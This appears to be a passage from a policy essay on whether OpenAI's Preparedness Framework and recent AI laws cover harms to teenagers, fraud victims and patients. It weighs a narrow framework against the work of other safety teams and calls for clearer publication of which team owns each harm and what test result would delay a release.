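Six of the eight rows cover the novice, and the frameworks and laws in those rows rate the case as similarly serious. Whether the Code covers the fraudster depends on whether 5,000 pensioners are a "large population", which the Code requires for harmful manipulation. California's law doesn't cover the fraudster, because the fraudster supervised the model by reading the replies and stole far less than $1 billion.

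A developer could include the 14-year-old on its first list under the Code and then remove the case, as with the flattering chatbot, because weaker models can cause the same harm. SB 243 imposes duties on how the product operates but none on testing it.

Whether anyone must study the nurse's over-reliance depends on what the hospital bought. If it bought a high-risk medical device, the provider would have to consider over-reliance, though generally only from August 2028. If the nurse uses a general assistant whose provider consistently rules out using it for medical decisions, nothing in the table clearly requires anyone to study over-reliance.

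The table covers frameworks and laws, and a developer may test for more than either requires.

### The argument for a narrow framework

Developers have good reasons to leave many harms out of their frameworks. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude", and that its wider "safety stack" deals with many lesser harms. A framework that can stop a release has to be selective, because if any foreseeable harm could stop one, the company would either release very little or set the thresholds too loosely to protect anyone from a pandemic. Different harms also require different expertise, and people who understand virology are rarely the best people to judge a conversation with a lonely teenager.

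The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the other teams' work. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists nine safety publications from between 7 October and 9 November 2026. They include an account of influence operations, new protections for teenagers, a revised Model Spec and documents on particular models. So OpenAI does work on harms outside the Preparedness Framework, and publishes some of it.

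The evidence is best for children. OpenAI publishes test scores for users under 18, and its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* describes a separate version of the product for them. The 14-year-old in the table therefore gets much more attention than the Preparedness Framework row suggests. But even if another team is responsible for a harm, that team may not have dealt with it. *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports that Common Sense Media tested the teen version and found that it failed in five key areas.

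OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027 and to restrict practical information about weapons for under-18s, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). If the report includes failure rates and the number of people affected, outsiders will be able to check the reply much better than they can now.

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra covers how the model responds when someone asks for help with fraud. That would catch an openly dishonest request, but a fraudster might ask only for a warm message from a grandson who has lost his wallet, which the model has little reason to refuse. To study that case, testers would have to examine what a person could do with many harmless-looking answers, as they already do for biological weapons.

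The nurse is the least visible of the four. HealthBench measures the quality of a model's answers about health, but over-trust depends on what people do with the answers. Suppose an old model gets 2% of doses wrong and the nurse, who checks every answer, catches 95% of the mistakes. Then 0.1% of the doses that reach patients are wrong. If a new model gets only 0.5% wrong but the nurse stops checking, 0.5% of the doses that reach patients are wrong, five times as many as before, even though the model's test score has improved. A developer would need to watch nurses using the model to find this problem.

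The other teams' results may also have less influence on the decision to release a model. The Preparedness Framework sets out who reviews the tests of tracked risks and what must happen if a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol despite its lower score in long conversations about self-harm. That may have been the right decision, but OpenAI had published no minimum score for releasing it.

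Outsiders can't easily tell how the work is divided, either. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, and OpenAI replied that the team still existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). If outsiders can't establish whether OpenAI's best-known safety team still exists, they are poorly placed to judge whether a less prominent one is protecting the nurse. OpenAI could resolve much of this doubt without widening the framework, by publishing which team is responsible for each harm the framework leaves out and what test result would delay a release.
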